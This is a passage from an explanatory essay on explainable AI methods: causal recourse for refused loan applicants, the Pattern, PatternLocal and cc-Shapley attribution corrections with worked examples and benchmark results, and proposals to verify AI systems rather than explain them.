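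But the method needs the right equations and assumes no hidden confounders. If our applicant would really save only 10% of a raise, a salary of $85,000 brings the savings to $26,000 and the bank's total to $215,000. That total is too low, so an applicant who followed the advice would be refused again. Records of past customers may not reveal how much of a raise the applicant would save. People with wealthy parents may have both higher salaries and larger savings, so savings can rise with salary across customers even if a raise has little effect on anyone's savings. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that one can learn a causal model from data by assuming no hidden confounding, but that this assumption can be unrealistic.

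Haufe and colleagues report that Karimi's later work showed that recourse generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which observational data alone cannot provide. Karimi and colleagues therefore developed methods that need only partial knowledge. A bank that knows only that the share lies between 10% and 30% could tell the applicant to aim for a salary of about $92,000, which is enough anywhere in that range. This target may be up to $7,000 higher than the applicant needs.

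These equations also cover only the bank's decision, not default, so they cannot show whether a higher salary would make the applicant more likely to repay.

### Attributions corrected for the data

Other researchers keep feature attribution but correct it using the training data. The Pattern method, which Haufe and others introduced in 2014 for linear models, replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together.

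In the earlier suppressor example, the weights are 0.703 for the informative feature x₁ and −0.711 for the suppressor x₂. The two features have a covariance of 0.506, and x₂ has a variance of 0.5. The score of the suppressor is therefore

Cov(x₂, f) = 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 ≈ 0

When x₂ is high, x₁ also tends to be high, and their effects on the output cancel. The informative feature keeps a positive score.

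The drawback of this correction is that it can give a score to a feature the model ignores, if that feature rises and falls with the model's output. If a court's model uses only age and prior offences, for example, race can still get a Pattern score, just as it appeared in ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS. Pattern therefore identifies features that vary with the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. That may be what a scientist looking for leads wants, but someone investigating whether a model takes race into account needs to know which features it uses.

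PatternLocal, a method from Gjølbye and colleagues, extends the idea to nonlinear models. It first fits a linear formula around one case, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with the formula's output across real training examples, giving more weight to those near the case. It uses the formula's output instead of the true labels because an explanation based on the labels would describe the task and not the model.

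A toy example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent. The label depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so x₃ is a suppressor. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), in which d cancels. At the point (2, 1, 1), the slopes of this product are 2, 1 and −1, so a gradient explanation gives x₃ a weight of the same size as x₂. PatternLocal turns the slopes into scores proportional to 2, 1 and 0.

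The derivation assumes that the features vary together near the case as they do in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood they would hardly vary together, and the scores would move back towards the slopes. The user has to choose a neighbourhood large enough to show the correlations but small enough to describe this one prediction.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a collection of artificial images whose labels depend on Tetris-like shapes. PatternLocal did much better than other attribution methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and correlated background noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better.

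The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows how far the highlighted importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and what share of the importance fell outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Outside lesions, whole map | Distance, top regions | Outside lesions, top regions |
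|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

On whole maps, PatternLocal had the second-worst distance of the nine methods. It had the best distance only when the researchers dropped all regions except those with an importance above 0.9, where the maximum is 1. They argue that this is more realistic because people look at the most important regions. Even then, Integrated Gradients put more of its importance on the lesions on average, although its results varied greatly between images. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" is therefore too strong. But PatternLocal beat LIME on every measure in the table, at least slightly, which suggests that the correction itself helps.

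The researchers also tuned the methods' settings on images with known right answers, which a hospital would not have for real scans. This may have favoured PatternLocal, which had four settings to tune where LIME had one. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each case and images that line up with one another, as brain scans do but everyday photographs do not. The published version adds a test on brain-wave recordings, where the explanations were physiologically plausible, though this is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer.

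Pattern scores features one at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep the combinations by using a causal model. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test, and the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate) + 40 × (1 if diabetic, otherwise 0) + noise

In this model, 15% of patients have diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 97% after a breakfast with 30 grams of carbohydrate but only 0.2% after one with 90 grams, because the larger breakfast already explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective. Martin and Haufe replace each step of the Shapley calculation with

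E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the target, Xⱼ is the feature to be scored and do(S) means setting the other features in S by intervention instead of observing them. If someone could set the glucose reading by hand, it would no longer be evidence about either breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero.

In one set of diabetes data, the score for body mass index had made a high index seem to lower the risk of diabetes, and the correction reversed the score's sign. But the correction again requires knowing which features cause which. Its formula also uses the target rather than a particular model's output, so it is better suited to learning about diabetes than to finding a fault in one hospital's software.

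### Starting with the question

Haufe and colleagues think that XAI's difficulties come from designing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards. They point out that a regulator may ask whether a hiring model treats women unfairly, a doctor whether a diagnosis depends on a confounder, and a developer which inputs are safe to delete. No current method answers all three. They propose a procedure with six steps, which we can apply to the refused borrower:

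1. Find out what information people need. The borrower wants to know how to get the loan next time.
2. Turn this into a formal problem. Karimi and colleagues did so when they asked for the cheapest intervention that changes the decision.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse the method mathematically. For recourse, this step revealed how much causal knowledge the advice requires.
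5. Test the method on data with known answers, such as simulated borrowers whose savings follow equations that the researchers wrote.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness and clear presentation.

The procedure would have exposed some of the failures described in earlier sections before anyone relied on the tools. For example, a developer who had defined the question as "will the output rise if this entry rises?" could have learned, from a proof, that SHAP cannot reliably answer it.

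The second step is the hardest to check. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no formal test can establish whether a definition captures what people wanted to know, and they recommend that teams from several disciplines agree on it. For example, their own requirement that an important feature be associated with the target suits someone looking for single risk factors, but it excludes the pair of gene variants described earlier, which cause a disease only when a person has exactly one of them. They also warn that simulated data cannot cover every real condition, so a method that passes the fifth step may still fail when a bank uses it.

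### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues, including Haufe and Karimi, propose to stop explaining black boxes to the people who use them. They compare AI to medicine, where patients rely on doctors and pharmacists without understanding how a drug works. Experts in each field would test AI systems under standard protocols, certify their performance, keep audit trails and challenge doubtful outputs. Other people could then rely on the outputs that experts had verified. Developers would still study the inside of models to debug and steer them, but would not present the results as reasons for a decision.

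They consider having experts check the explanations as well, but reject this compromise because an expert's approval would only make an unfaithful explanation more persuasive. They add that an incomplete explanation needs a second explanation of how it relates to the model, which needs a third, and so on. The first argument is strong when experts judge only whether an explanation sounds right. The second is not strong, because an incomplete explanation needs a test rather than another explanation. Anyone with access to the model can change its inputs, run it again and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

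As evidence of harm, Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even though it came with explanations. The explanations did not prevent the drop, but this result doesn't show that they made it worse, since biased advice would probably lower accuracy without them too.

Verification works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as when an expert runs a piece of software or repeats a laboratory measurement. A loan officer cannot check today whether an applicant will default within 18 months, and if the bank refuses the loan, it never finds out. The bank can certify the model's average accuracy on past borrowers, but that figure is the same for every applicant and does not show whether a particular refusal was based on a mistake in the applicant's file.

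Accuracy tests can also miss a shortcut that works in all the test data, as the patient's position did for the COVID-19 networks. Afroogh and colleagues would let developers keep tools for finding such problems, so mainly people outside the company would lose out. A refused applicant could no longer point out that three credit inquiries were for the same car, because nobody would have told them that inquiries mattered. US lenders would still have to state their reasons for a refusal.

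The two proposals are compatible for decisions like this one. A lender could use an additive model, have independent experts test it on new borrowers, and tell each applicant which terms in the model lowered their score. The applicant would learn how the lender reached its decision, but not what would make them more likely to repay. A lender that screens applications with a language model has no such simple formula to show, so it would have to rely more on verification.
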